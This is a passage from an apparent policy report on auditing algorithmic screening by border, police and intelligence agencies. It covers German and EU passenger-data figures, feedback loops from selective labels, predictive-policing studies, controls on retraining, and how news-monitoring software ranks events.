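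Border agencies can measure errors more easily, because customs officers can search some arriving passengers at random. A quick look in a suitcase is less intrusive than inspecting a month of phone records, and smugglers are probably more common among passengers on some routes than couriers were among Pakistani phone users.

### What the passenger figures show

Passenger screening produces more published statistics. Members of the German parliament asked the federal government about its system, and the government's answers are in *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (Bundesregierung, 2025), which covers 2024, and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026). Both report matches with police databases separately from matches with "patterns", the German term for pre-determined criteria.

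| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once | 153.7 million | 176.9 million |
| Cases from database matches | 207,409 | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 6,831 | 4,615 |
| Cases that officials confirmed by hand and passed on | 89,982 | 100,406 |
| Confirmed share of all cases | 42% | 41% |
| Measures after officers met a wanted person | 10,426 | 12,819 |
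| Arrests among these measures | 1,525 | 1,556 |

So officials rejected nearly six in ten automated cases. The 41% doesn't measure the precision of the criteria, because almost all of these cases came from databases, where confirming a match can mean only that the booking refers to the person or object in the alert. In 2025, 76,204 of the transmissions concerned objects, and the government has no evaluation of the results. The police were also already looking for the people who were arrested.

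An auditor of learned criteria would be most interested in the patterns, because they are meant to find people who are not yet on any list. The government published no separate figure for confirmed pattern matches, and an auditor cannot calculate one from the total. Officials would have confirmed 41.4% of the database cases if they had rejected all 4,615 pattern cases in 2025, and 39.5% if they had confirmed every pattern case. Both rates are plausible, so the precision of the patterns could be anything from 0% to 100%.

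The missing figure would be easy to collect, because the patterns produced fewer than 13 cases a day and officials could record the outcome of each. In October 2025 the unit was running 83 patterns, 53 of them for the federal police, and the oldest had been in use since December 2021. After almost four years, officials should be able to show how many of that pattern's matches were worth passing on.

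The EU-wide figures are less detailed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, cites European Commission statistics for 2019. Automated processing flagged 0.59% of passengers for further examination, and units passed on 0.11% to the authorities, or about 19% of those flagged. In Germany in 2025, about 0.14% of passengers were flagged and 41% of those were confirmed. The difference may be weak evidence about accuracy, because Germany combines several hits on the same passenger and flight into one case, and countries can use different databases.

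The small numbers don't show whether the system selects the right people, since a lottery that selected 0.11% of passengers would produce an equally small group. The Commission nevertheless regards them as a sign that the system delivers targeted results. As eucrim, a publication on European criminal law, summarises the argument, the system finds high-risk travellers without affecting honest ones because units transfer data on so few passengers. But for every million passengers, officials also examined about 4,800 people by hand and then did not report them.

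Outsiders cannot fill the gaps by studying the software, because there is little public information on how these systems assess passengers (*Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication*, 2023).

### When a weak filter is still worth using

A detector can save a lot of work even if nine out of ten of its flags are wrong. If there were 1,000 couriers, the second forest would reduce 55 million selectors to 4,900 and still include half the couriers. A phone on the shorter list would be more than 5,000 times as likely to belong to a courier as one drawn at random. Doctors screen for disease in a similar way, giving many people a cheap first test and then giving a better one to those who test positive. The EU court accepted a version of this argument when it relied on human review to catch false matches.

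The defence holds only if the second check is good, and in particular if it uses different evidence from the first. Suppose analysts check the 4,900 phones against informers' reports, and this keeps 90% of the couriers but only 1% of the others. That leaves 450 couriers and 44 innocent people, a precision of 91%. Now suppose the analysts check maps of the phones' journeys instead. The 4,400 innocent people are on the list because they travel like couriers, so the maps may look suspicious for half of them. The analysts would then review every flag and again keep 450 couriers, but also 2,200 innocent people, a precision of only 17%.

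The first step after a flag also has to be mild. Looking briefly at records the agency already lawfully holds is easier to justify than putting someone on a no-fly list, and no filter with 10% precision could justify a strike. The agency has to delete a flag once it has cleared the person, or the unexplained mark will make the next analyst suspicious. If the agency runs the detector every month, it should also count how many times the detector flags the same innocent people, because a lorry driver who travels like a courier in March will probably do so in April.

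The filter must also beat a simpler alternative. The agency could take the 4,900 phones that used the most cell towers and count the known couriers among them. If the forest finds only about as many, its 80 features have added little accuracy and made the filter harder to understand. Analysts should not treat a low score as clearance, because a detector that misses half of all couriers gives them almost no reason to drop a suspect they have found by other means.

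### Figures to demand

For any system of this kind, an auditor should ask the agency for:

- the number of people, phones or bookings scored in a stated period, and the number flagged at the threshold in actual use;
- the number of confirmed targets in the test, counted as separate people, with an account of how the agency found each of them and whether travel or any other model feature played a part;
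- the miss rate as a fraction, such as "3 of 7", with its confidence interval;
- the false alarm rate as a count from a sample that the developers did not use in training, with a description of who was in the sample;
- precision from a random sample of flags that investigators followed up, with unresolved cases listed separately and not counted as successes;
- the same precision recalculated for a low, a middle and a high guess at the base rate;
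- the earlier scores of targets whom the agency later discovered without the system's help;
- results for every version of the model that the developers tried, and for a simple rule that flags the same number of people;
- separate outcomes for watch-list matches and for each pattern or model;
- the number of people flagged wrongly more than once, and the date on which the agency deleted each false flag.

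## Detecting and breaking feedback loops

An agency can report all these figures honestly and still be misled, because its system influences which cases anyone examines. Suppose a border agency's model gives high scores to passengers from Airport A. Officers search more of them and find more smugglers, partly because they searched more people. The agency adds these smugglers to its training data, and the next version of the model scores passengers from Airport A higher still. Every record is accurate, but the agency has learned little about smugglers from Airport B because officers searched few passengers from there.

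Loops like this have three causes, which often occur together. An agency gets labels only for the cases it examines, examining people creates new records about them, and people change their behaviour in response to the system.

### Labels for examined cases only

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases are labeled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him, so software that predicts missed court dates can be trained only on people whom judges chose to release. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), medical researchers described a similar problem in 1983, which they called verification bias. It arises when only some patients go on to have the definitive test.

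Selective labels distort the testing of a model as well as its training. Suppose 100 of 10,000 passengers are smugglers, and officers search the 200 passengers the old model flagged and find 20 smugglers. The developers test a new model on those 200 people. It flags 19 of the 20 known smugglers, so its miss rate appears to be 5%. If it flags none of the 80 smugglers nobody searched, its real miss rate is 81%. The same test can understate the performance of a better model. If a model flags 50 of the other 80 smugglers, the test leaves them out. If the developers instead include the unsearched passengers and label them all "not a smuggler", the test counts those 50 as false alarms.

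Statisticians can correct for some of this, but only under strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the person who chose the cases may have seen something that the records omit. A customs officer may stop a man because he is sweating. The database contains his route and cash payment but not the sweating, so the model attributes the officer's success to the route and payment. The standard corrections assume that this doesn't happen and that every kind of case had some chance of selection.

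Retraining only on examined cases can go very wrong even if nobody's behaviour changes. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with two groups whose members all have the same label. The model has a single weight, which sets how strongly it favours one group. With labels for everybody, the best weight would be zero. But the model gets labels only from the group it already favours, and retraining raises the weight to the highest value the developers allow.

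### Attention that creates records

An agency that watches a phone collects messages, contacts and reports that it would not otherwise have. Making the phone a selector can also raise the scores of everyone its owner calls, because they are now one step from a selector in the call graph. Analysts then select some of these people too, which raises their contacts' scores.

A search that finds nothing can still reinforce a feedback loop. If an engineer adds a feature for "number of previous inspections" without including the results, a woman whom officers have searched and cleared three times looks more suspicious than a woman they have never stopped. An auditor should look for any feature whose value rises when the agency pays attention to someone.

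### People who respond to the system

Smugglers who learn that cash attracts attention will pay by card. Researchers call a prediction performative when using it changes the population it describes. Their central concept is the stable point:

*Model M is stable if, among all the models the developers could choose, M has the lowest average error on D(M), the population as it behaves while M is in use.*

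Retraining a stable model on new data gives back the same model. An invented example shows how an agency might reach one. Suppose the best weight for cash payment next month depends on this month's weight, because smugglers react to it:

*next weight = 60 − 0.5 × current weight*

Starting at 60, the weight goes to 30, 45 and 37.5, and eventually settles at 40. If smugglers react three times as strongly, the formula becomes 60 − 1.5 × the current weight. A stable point still exists, at 24, but retraining doesn't reach it. From 30, the weight goes to 15, 37.5, 3.75 and 54.4, with wider swings each time.

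*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, gives *ε < γ/β* as the general condition for repeated retraining to converge to a single stable point. ε measures how much the population changes when the model changes, γ is how sharply the error measure curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly the error measure's slope changes with the data and the model. The theorem does not guarantee convergence if this condition fails or if the error measure lacks the required shape, as it usually does for neural networks.

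A model can be stable, meaning that retraining barely changes it, without being good. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that stable models are close to the best achievable in some cases. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs other cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available once people have reacted to it. An agency therefore cannot defend a model by saying that its last four retrainings changed almost nothing.

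### The Oakland simulation

The best public evidence on feedback comes from policing. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared police drug records from Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived. The estimate combined a synthetic population matching the city's demographics with a 2011 national survey on drug use. It suggested that residents used drugs at fairly similar rates across the city. But police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than in areas outside them.

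Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software. For each day of 2011, they noted which parts of the city the algorithm would have picked for extra policing. Black residents would have experienced this policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey showed similar drug use in both groups.

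This result shows bias in the records but no loop, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the data. To create a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted areas and the rest then kept growing.

The 20% was an assumption, so a city cannot use the simulation to measure how strong its own loop is. PredPol also told Mic that it did not forecast drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively (*(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*). The Markup (2021) notes that the study didn't use any forecasts that police had received. Another objection was that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive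 Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports.

These objections weaken the study as evidence about PredPol's product, but they matter less to someone auditing an intelligence agency. For that auditor, drug crime is the closest comparison because a drug sale, like a courier's journey, usually enters the records only if someone was already looking, whereas burglary victims call the police.

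### An urn with 60 red balls and 40 black ones

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the Oakland result with a mathematical urn model. In a version about border searches, officers have already found 60 smugglers in one group of travellers and 40 in another, though 10% of travellers in each group are smugglers. The urn starts with a red ball for each smuggler found in the first group and a black ball for each one found in the second. An officer draws a ball, puts it back, and searches a traveller from the matching group. If she finds a smuggler, she adds another ball of that colour.

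Suppose officers make 1,000 searches per round. On average, they make 600 in the red group and find 60 smugglers, and make 400 in the black group and find 40. The urn now has 120 red and 80 black balls. The officers have twice as much data, but the original imbalance remains because the expected split of searches is still 60 to 40.

If the agency instead searches only the group with more past finds, it makes all 1,000 searches in the red group and finds 100 smugglers. The count of finds becomes 160 to 40, and the agency never searches the black group again.

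The remedy is to divide each find by the chance that officers would look there. The 60 red finds count as 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and the 40 black finds as 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The weighted count becomes 160 to 140, and every later round adds another 100 to each side.

| Red group's share of the labels | Attention follows labels | Attention goes only to the leading group | Finds weighted by the inverse of the chance of looking |
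|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 round | 60% | 80% | 53% |
| After 2 rounds | 60% | 87% | 52% |
| After 10 rounds | 60% | 96% | 50.5% |

The 60% in the second column is an average over many possible histories. Ensign and colleagues show that in any one history, the share of red settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. With 60 red and 40 black, the share has a 95% chance of ending between about 50% and 69%. With 6 and 4, the range is about 30% to 86%. An agency that starts with only a few labels could therefore end up with almost any split, and could not tell from its own data that anything was wrong.

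This can go wrong even when the groups' rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if 10% of one group and 11% of the other are smugglers, searches allocated according to past labels will, with probability 1, eventually go entirely to the second group. But this can take a very long time. Starting from 50 balls of each colour and ignoring random variation, the second group's share would take about 67,000 searches to reach 60%, and more than a trillion finds to reach 90%. Under the leading-group rule, it reaches 96% in 10,000 searches. An auditor should therefore worry more about how the agency turns scores into searches than about a small difference between groups.

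Residents' reports slow the feedback loop in police data, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues tested this using estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, the one with the most recorded incidents and one chosen at random. A fair division would have sent 61% of police to the first area. When their model counted only crimes that patrols discovered, it eventually sent all police to the first area. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives a share of about 66%.

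"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" also tested a version of the inverse weighting on PredPol's algorithm. If the algorithm sent police to an area 90% of the time, the correction discarded about 90% of the incidents that patrols discovered there. The predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct split instead of varying wildly from run to run. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search one group more thoroughly than another, weighting by the chance of a search won't correct the difference.

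### Evidence from deployments and newer simulations

There is less evidence from real patrols, and it doesn't settle the question. PredPol's founders ran a randomised trial in Los Angeles where the software chose the areas to patrol on some days and human analysts chose them on others. According to The Markup, they found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests either way. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trial didn't examine where police would concentrate after long-term use. The trial also compared the software with analysts, who can create their own feedback loop if they plan patrols from recent arrests.

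Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, using the city's crime records from 2019. They compared PredPol's algorithm with two versions of hot spots policing, a simpler method that sends officers to places with many past crimes. One version used the past month of records and the other a longer history. They ran every method 20 times in each of eight scenarios, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there.

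PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest average gap between the shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. But its distribution of police across neighbourhoods became less equal over time in all eight. With hot spots policing, the distribution became less equal in six scenarios when the method used one month of records, and in only three when it used the longer history. An agency that replaced its model with hot spots policing would therefore still have a feedback loop, though it might develop more slowly.

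The direction of the bias also depended on the data. PredPol's algorithm shifted its targeting towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used records of all crimes. Bias sometimes shrank temporarily because the crime pattern had changed and targeting was shifting from one group to the other. An auditor who sees a gap narrow over three months therefore can't assume that the feedback loop has ended.

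The Baltimore study has serious limits, because it treats the recorded crimes as all the crimes that occurred and its simulated patrols never deter anyone. But Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chapman and others that isolates the loop more clearly. Chapman's team spread invented crimes evenly and at random across a map, and sent police to the ten areas that the algorithm ranked highest. Hot spots appeared, but none formed when the researchers stopped feeding the patrols' findings back into the algorithm.

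Insurance is a closer match to border searches, because an insurer confirms fraud only in the claims it investigates. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulates an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest scores. The insurer's model could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud no matter how many claims the insurer investigated. The model did appear to learn the pattern when the insurer picked claims at random, with higher-scoring claims more likely to be picked. The researchers have not proved that this always works.

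### From patrols to phones and passengers

The urn model applies wherever an agency uses past labels to decide where to look and gets its new labels by looking. The loop could be worse in intelligence work than in policing. Analysts who receive a list of the 500 highest-scoring phones follow something close to the leading-group rule, under which the loop runs away fastest. They also have few equivalents of the crime reports that slowed the loop in Oakland. Even a tip from a foreign service might not be independent, because that service might have become interested in a man after the agency asked about him.

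In the urn model, an officer adds a ball only when she finds a real smuggler. An intelligence agency may add a label on suspicion alone, as the NSA's analysts did with SKYNET's circular labels, so the loop can grow even if the agency never finds a courier. Targets also have strong reasons to evade detection, so the data can change faster than burglary data.

On the other hand, agencies can clear people. Another offence can always happen on a street, but an analyst who establishes that a phone belongs to a lorry driver can record that and stop looking. If the agency keeps such results and trains on them, it has a check on the feedback loop that the urn model lacks. The percentages from Oakland and Baltimore should not be applied to phones or passengers, because nobody outside the agencies has measured how strong the loops are there.

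### Tracing where the labels came from

An auditor can start with the training data. For each label, she should record what led the agency to examine that case, and whether the person who assigned the label could see the model's score. Suppose a border agency has 1,000 examples labelled "smuggler". Of these, 700 came from searches that the model prompted, 180 from officers' own suspicions, 70 from outside tips and 50 from random searches.

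She can then retrain the model without the 700 and see who gets flagged. If the share of flags for passengers from Airport A falls from 75% to 55%, the loop probably contributed to the higher figure. But the drop could also come from using a smaller training set, so she should also retrain on 300 examples drawn at random from all 1,000. If Airport A's share stays near 75%, the source of the labels is a better explanation for the drop than the size of the training set.

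The "not a smuggler" labels also need to be traced, because a passenger whom officers searched and cleared is different from one they never searched. Tracing labels is easy if officers record the reason for each search at the time. Years later it is slow and often impossible, and an agency may refuse to disclose that a label came from an informer.

### Comparing flags with an independent measure

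Suppose Airport A's share of flags rises from 60% to 80% in a year. The rise could come from a runaway loop or from smugglers moving there. The auditor needs a measure that the model did not influence, such as the results of random searches. If random searches keep finding smugglers equally often at both airports, the evidence does not support Airport A's growing share of flags.

An independent measure can have its own bias. Semsar and colleagues describe research on Bogotá by Akpinar and others, whose models used victims' reports instead of arrests. The models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom reported crimes. Tips to an intelligence agency probably depend similarly on which communities trust it or where it has informers.

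The measure also needs enough cases. With 100 smugglers from random searches, the auditor could estimate Airport A's share to within about 10 percentage points, barely enough to distinguish 50% from 60%. If 0.5% of travellers are smugglers, finding 100 would take about 20,000 random searches.

### Reserving some searches for chance

Random searches give every passenger some chance of being examined, which the inverse weighting requires. In the urn model, weighting cannot correct the results of a rule that always searches the leading group, because the other group is never searched and there are no finds from it to weight.

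Random searches reduce the number of targets found, by an amount that depends on how the agency chooses the random cases. For example, an agency might search 100 of 10,000 passengers in a day. Its model correctly gives 100 passengers a 20% chance of being smugglers and the other 9,900 a 0.5% chance. Searching only the top 100 finds about 20 smugglers. Reserving ten searches for passengers picked at random from the rest finds about 18. Drawing passengers in proportion to their scores, as Revelas and colleagues propose, would use 71 of the 100 searches on the low-scoring group and find only about six. Their method therefore finds far fewer targets when targets are rare, and a small fixed reserve is easier to defend.

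Ten random searches a day would find only about 18 smugglers a year, so results would come slowly. They would also be hard to use in training. A passenger in the low-scoring group has about a 1 in 990 chance of being selected, so a find there would get a weight of about 990, compared with about 1.1 for a find among the top 100, and one lucky search could change the whole model. Developers can cap the weights, but this brings back some of the bias.

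*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) suggests using part of the reserve on cases the model classifies with low confidence, since random selection often picks people it already classifies with high confidence. This helps the developers improve the model. An auditor still needs some purely random searches, because high-confidence classifications can be wrong.

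Valdrighi and colleagues offer a way to train with fewer random checks. For each unexamined case, their method takes a range for how likely it is to be a target, say 0% to 2%, and trains the model against the least favorable values in those ranges, rather than ignoring the cases or labeling them innocent. In lending simulations, this performed almost as well as training with every label. The agency still needs evidence for the range, and a range of 0% to 100% would give the model very little information.

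Randomly checking phones is harder to justify than randomly searching suitcases. Section 702 requires an analyst to have a particular reason for each target, so she cannot select foreigners' phones at random. An alternative is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness, which *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) mentions among existing methods for selective labels. If two teams receive similar leads, and one investigates 5% while the other investigates 10%, the second team's extra finds show what the first team missed. This comparison requires no new intrusion, but it reveals nothing about leads that neither team would investigate.

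Border agencies have struggled to use random inspections to test their targeting. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed two programmes that compared violations found in targeted inspections with those found in random ones. According to GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), inspectors did not always follow the sampling guidance or inspect the random travellers thoroughly enough, so the statistics may have been unreliable. When a random search misses a violation, targeted searches look more successful by comparison. In 2004, GAO found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had not fully set up random checks of cargo containers to test its targeting. In 2006, GAO's *Cargo Container Inspections* reported that CBP was not yet using the results of random inspections to assess the system.

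### A test set that nobody trains on

The agency should set aside some labelled cases before the model goes into use and never train on them. These cases should come from random searches, or at least from searches that no model prompted. Testing every later version on the same cases ensures that a better result does not come from easier cases or from labels that an earlier version helped to produce.

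Setting cases aside for testing leaves few for training when labels are scarce. An agency with seven known couriers that sets aside three has only four to learn from. The test set also becomes outdated. If smugglers have stopped paying cash, a model that still relies on cash payments will do well on cases from 2023 but badly on current passengers. If developers try 50 versions and keep the one that scores highest on the test set, they have fitted the model to that set without training on it.

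A reasonable compromise is to add new random cases each year, report each year's results separately, and have someone other than the developers run the test. For cases that nobody can investigate, the agency could ask analysts for a judgment without showing them the score. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* similarly uses doctors' estimates of how patients would have recovered if their treatment had gone differently. It evaluates those cases separately from patients whose outcomes are known. An agency should do the same, because an analyst's judgment is a guess rather than an observed outcome.

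### Retraining changes the criteria

Officials who rewrote the cash-ticket rule would expect someone to approve the new wording. Retraining a model changes its criteria just as much, but it can look like routine maintenance. It is also when a feedback loop enters the model, because the new labels take effect then. In EU passenger screening, changing the criteria without human review would break the Court's rule on pre-determined criteria. Requiring a person to review each retraining makes sense for any agency.

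GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2012) describes how CBP updated the weighted rules it used to score sea cargo without first checking whether the new version was more accurate than the alternatives or the version it replaced. People had written these rules, but updating machine-learned criteria raises the same problem. For the update, in early 2011, CBP considered five versions. Before choosing one, it estimated how many shipments each would class as high-risk, and thus how much work officers would have. It first measured the new version's accuracy 18 months later.

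The new version had scored as high-risk 6.3% of the shipments in which officers had found a possible threat and 3.6% of the examined shipments that contained no threat. The threats were stand-ins, such as other kinds of contraband, because nobody had ever found a terrorist weapon in a container. The figures also suffer from selective labels. Officers were supposed to hold every high-risk shipment for examination but examined only some of the others, so they were more likely to find a threat if it was in a high-risk shipment. The share of all shipments containing threats that the new version scored as high-risk could therefore be lower than 6.3%.

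The earlier version had caught about 20%, but CBP had since changed how it measured this, and GAO concluded that the two results were not meaningfully comparable. CBP had also set no target, so it had no agreed way to decide whether 6.3% was bad enough to require a change. It could have avoided both problems by running the old and new versions on the same past shipments and deciding beforehand what result it would accept.

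### Who gains a flag and who loses one

A comparison of versions should show which people are affected, because totals can hide large changes. Here an agency runs two versions on the same million bookings:

| | New version flags | New version does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Old version does not flag | 2,000 | 993,000 |

Both versions flag 5,000 bookings, so the estimated workload would not change, but 40% of the flags now fall on different bookings. The auditor should take random samples of the 2,000 new flags and the 2,000 dropped ones, and have officers investigate both samples where the law allows. She should also compare the two groups by nationality, route and any other trait that might reveal indirect discrimination.

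Some of the difference may be due to chance, so the agency should also retrain the old version on its old data with a new random seed. If that alone replaces 1,800 of the flags, the new labels probably explain little of the change. It would also be a problem in itself, because many flags would depend on the choice of seed.

A comparison on one day doesn't show how a system will behave after ten rounds of retraining. Semsar and colleagues recommend using local data to simulate a system's long-run behaviour before the system is used, and *FairSense* (2025) does this for several kinds of system, including predictive policing. The agency has to guess how people will respond, so such a simulation is better for finding dangerous settings than for predicting error rates.

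### Approving a new version

For every version, the agency should keep the weights, the code that creates the features, a copy of the training data with the source of each label, the random seed and the threshold. It should also record who approved the version and exactly when it went into and out of use. Without these records, an inspector cannot reproduce a past flag. The records take up storage and may preserve personal data that the agency would otherwise delete, so access to old copies should be limited to audits, complaints and court cases.

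Before the agency retrains the model, someone who did not produce the new labels should check a sample of them, paying most attention to what share came from each source. If 90% of the new "smuggler" labels came from the model's own flags, up from 70% the year before, the agency has a reason to delay retraining until it has results from more random searches, even if each label is correct.

When a new version of the model replaces an old one, the threshold needs its own approval. A threshold of 0.9 might flag 5,000 bookings under the old version and 9,000 under the new one, because the new version gives higher scores overall. Keeping it at 0.9 would nearly double the number of people affected. Raising it to keep 5,000 flags would preserve the workload but could change the miss rate. The agency should record which option it chose and why.

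Suppliers' updates should go through the same process. If the supplier provides a language model, the agency can require by contract that the supplier keep a named version available and give notice of changes. The agency can also run a few hundred test reports with known answers through the model every day to detect unannounced changes quickly, although this will catch only changes that affect the model's answers on those reports.

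Each approval should have an expiry date, so that continued use requires a decision. CBP's weights stayed in use for 18 months before anyone measured their accuracy, and a six-month expiry date could have forced an earlier assessment. But the period must be long enough to collect evidence. Two months provide little evidence about a model that leads to three confirmed finds a month. The agency also needs a tested fallback, such as the previous version or a simple written rule. Otherwise, officials will renew a poor model because they have nothing to replace it with.

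The agency should agree on grounds for withdrawal before it sees any results. Reasonable ones include:

- targeted searches that find no more smugglers per search than random ones;
- precision or a miss rate worse than the limit the agency set at approval;
- a growing share of flags for one group that independent evidence does not support;
- training labels whose source nobody can establish;
- an old flag that the agency cannot reproduce from its records;
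- a change by the supplier that the agency did not review.

A single bad month may be due to chance, especially when there are few finds, so a precision threshold should specify a number of cases as well as a percentage. Other failures can be identified without a statistical test. For example, if the agency cannot tell which version of the system flagged someone, it should stop using the system until it can.

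After an agency withdraws a version of a model, the labels that version led to are still in the training data, and a replacement trained on them can learn the same criteria. The agency has to mark those labels and test how leaving them out changes the replacement. It also has to find the people the old version flagged, decide whether other evidence supports each flag, and delete the flags that have none.

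## Checking systems that rank news and open-source reports

An agency that monitors the world's news must choose which articles to examine, just as a border post chooses which travellers to check. Software may take in 50,000 reports a day and show an analyst twenty. Auditors have an advantage here because most of the material is public, and they can reread what the software rejected without intruding on anyone.

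### From an article to an alert

Suppose a newspaper in northern Nigeria publishes a story in Hausa about gunmen attacking a village. News-monitoring software will collect and translate the story only if the newspaper is on its list of sources. GDELT, a free database of world news, does this for 65 languages. According to the GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold*, it translates stories as they arrive, and those languages make up 98.4% of the non-English news it monitors each day. Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues (2023) note in *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* that machine translation tends to pick words that are literally correct but that a native speaker would not choose. A later step that searches for a particular phrase can then miss the attack.

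The software also filters stories by topic. ICEWS, an American crisis-warning system that Lockheed Martin maintained, kept stories likely to concern politics and society and dropped sport and entertainment, according to *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset* (2016). A good system then merges articles about the same incident, though many do this badly or not at all.

The next step is coding, which records who did what to whom. Small differences in the text can change the record. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Algerian activist who goes on hunger strike against the security forces. Under the coding rules, he threatens when he announces the strike, protests when he carries it out, and yields when he ends it after negotiations.

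Finally, the software scores the event, perhaps by combining the number of articles, the number of deaths and a rating from a fixed scale such as the Goldstein scale, which rates types of event from hostile to cooperative. If the score is above a set threshold, the software produces an alert.

### Dictionaries, classifiers and language models

The oldest automatic coders use a dictionary that assigns verb phrases to event types. GDELT still worked this way when Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016) examined it in *Science*. The standard scheme, CAMEO, has more than 200 categories, and people had to find and define every phrase by hand, which *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016) calls "massively costly". Halterman and colleagues report that translating 9,000 phrases into Arabic took 15 students 750 hours.

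An auditor can read a dictionary and see what is missing. The public CAMEO dictionary, for example, had no phrases for roadside bombings or sexual assault. In a comparison with hand-coded events in Nigeria, a dataset built on it contained between 0% and 30% of the events in five categories. Dictionaries also handle context poorly, since "rolled into town" means something different after "an aid convoy" than after "an armored column".

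POLECAT, which replaced ICEWS in April 2023, uses trained classifiers. It takes in news in seven languages from over a thousand sources, according to *POLECAT Documentation*. One classifier detects whether an article reports a protest, for example, and others detect whether it was a riot or a hunger strike. Slides by Schrodt, one of POLECAT's developers, put the training set at 250 to 500 examples per category. Another model answers questions about the text, such as "Where was the demonstration held?", and the software matches the answers with Wikipedia articles and a list of place names.

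The 2023 version processed only the first 1,024 characters of an article, after some cleaning, and discarded round-ups that covered several stories. It would therefore not have recorded a village attack reported in the third item of a news digest. Some of the tests were also very small. The developers tested the classifier for assassinations on two texts. Their classifiers for one broad category, rejections, averaged 46% accuracy on 62 texts. They warn that even the high scores may not hold for real data.

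A large language model can work from the codebook, the written definitions that human coders use. This makes it easy to add a category, because nobody has to label hundreds of examples.

ACLED, which tracks armed conflict and protest, still relies on researchers to read reports and code them by hand. Other projects often use its data as the correct answers when testing software, although ACLED's researchers also depend on what their sources send them.

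### Who decided what matters

In a dictionary system, whoever wrote the phrases and the hostility scale determines what counts as significant. In POLECAT, the developers' labels teach the classifiers to recognize a protest, but not to judge its importance. Judgments of importance enter earlier, through filters that remove financial news and stories mainly about crime, partly with classifiers trained on examples. Removing those stories may be sensible for studying diplomacy, but it could hide a lot in a country where drug gangs fight the army.

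If an event's score depends on how many articles cover it, newspaper editors have decided what is significant. If the agency trains a ranking model on the articles its analysts opened or cited, the model learns from those analysts' choices, and indirectly from those of the managers who assigned their subjects. If a desk spent last year watching one border, the model will learn to rank reports about that border higher. If a language model is told to "flag significant events", the people who rated its answers for the supplier have helped decide what is significant.

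An auditor should ask for each of these judgments separately, along with the date it was made, because an agency that retrains its ranking model every month may still be using a crime filter designed years ago for another purpose.

### Forty articles against two

Two hypothetical incidents happen on the same day. In the capital, protesters scuffle with guards outside a ministry, and 40 articles report it. In a remote district, gunmen kill 11 villagers, and two local outlets report it. Of the 40 articles, 36 copy one news agency's report, three restate the agency's facts in their own words, and one comes from a reporter who was there. The two local outlets each spoke to their own witnesses.

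| What the score counts | Scuffle in the capital | Attack on the village |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 40 | 2 |
| Different texts, after removing copies | 5 | 2 |
| Independent sources | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths | 0 | 11 |

A score based on the number of articles ranks the scuffle ahead of the other incident by 20 to 1. Removing identical text cuts that lead to 2.5 to 1 but doesn't change the order. The two incidents tie only when the software counts independent sources, and it can then rank them by number of deaths. If the software lists every article separately, the scuffle can fill all twenty places on the screen.

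An agency that removes duplicate articles also has to reset its alert threshold, or it may simply get fewer alerts. With a threshold of ten articles, the scuffle triggers an alert before the duplicates are removed, but neither incident does afterwards.

The volume of coverage is still useful information, because editors around the world are independent of the agency and rarely ignore events such as coups. Wang and colleagues note that GDELT and ICEWS were not designed to remove duplicates, and that users have sometimes treated repetition as a sign of importance. The GDELT Project publishes a table of every mention of each event, so anyone can score events by how often they are mentioned. But this score identifies events that the press already considers important, and an intelligence agency presumably wants to know about some events before then.

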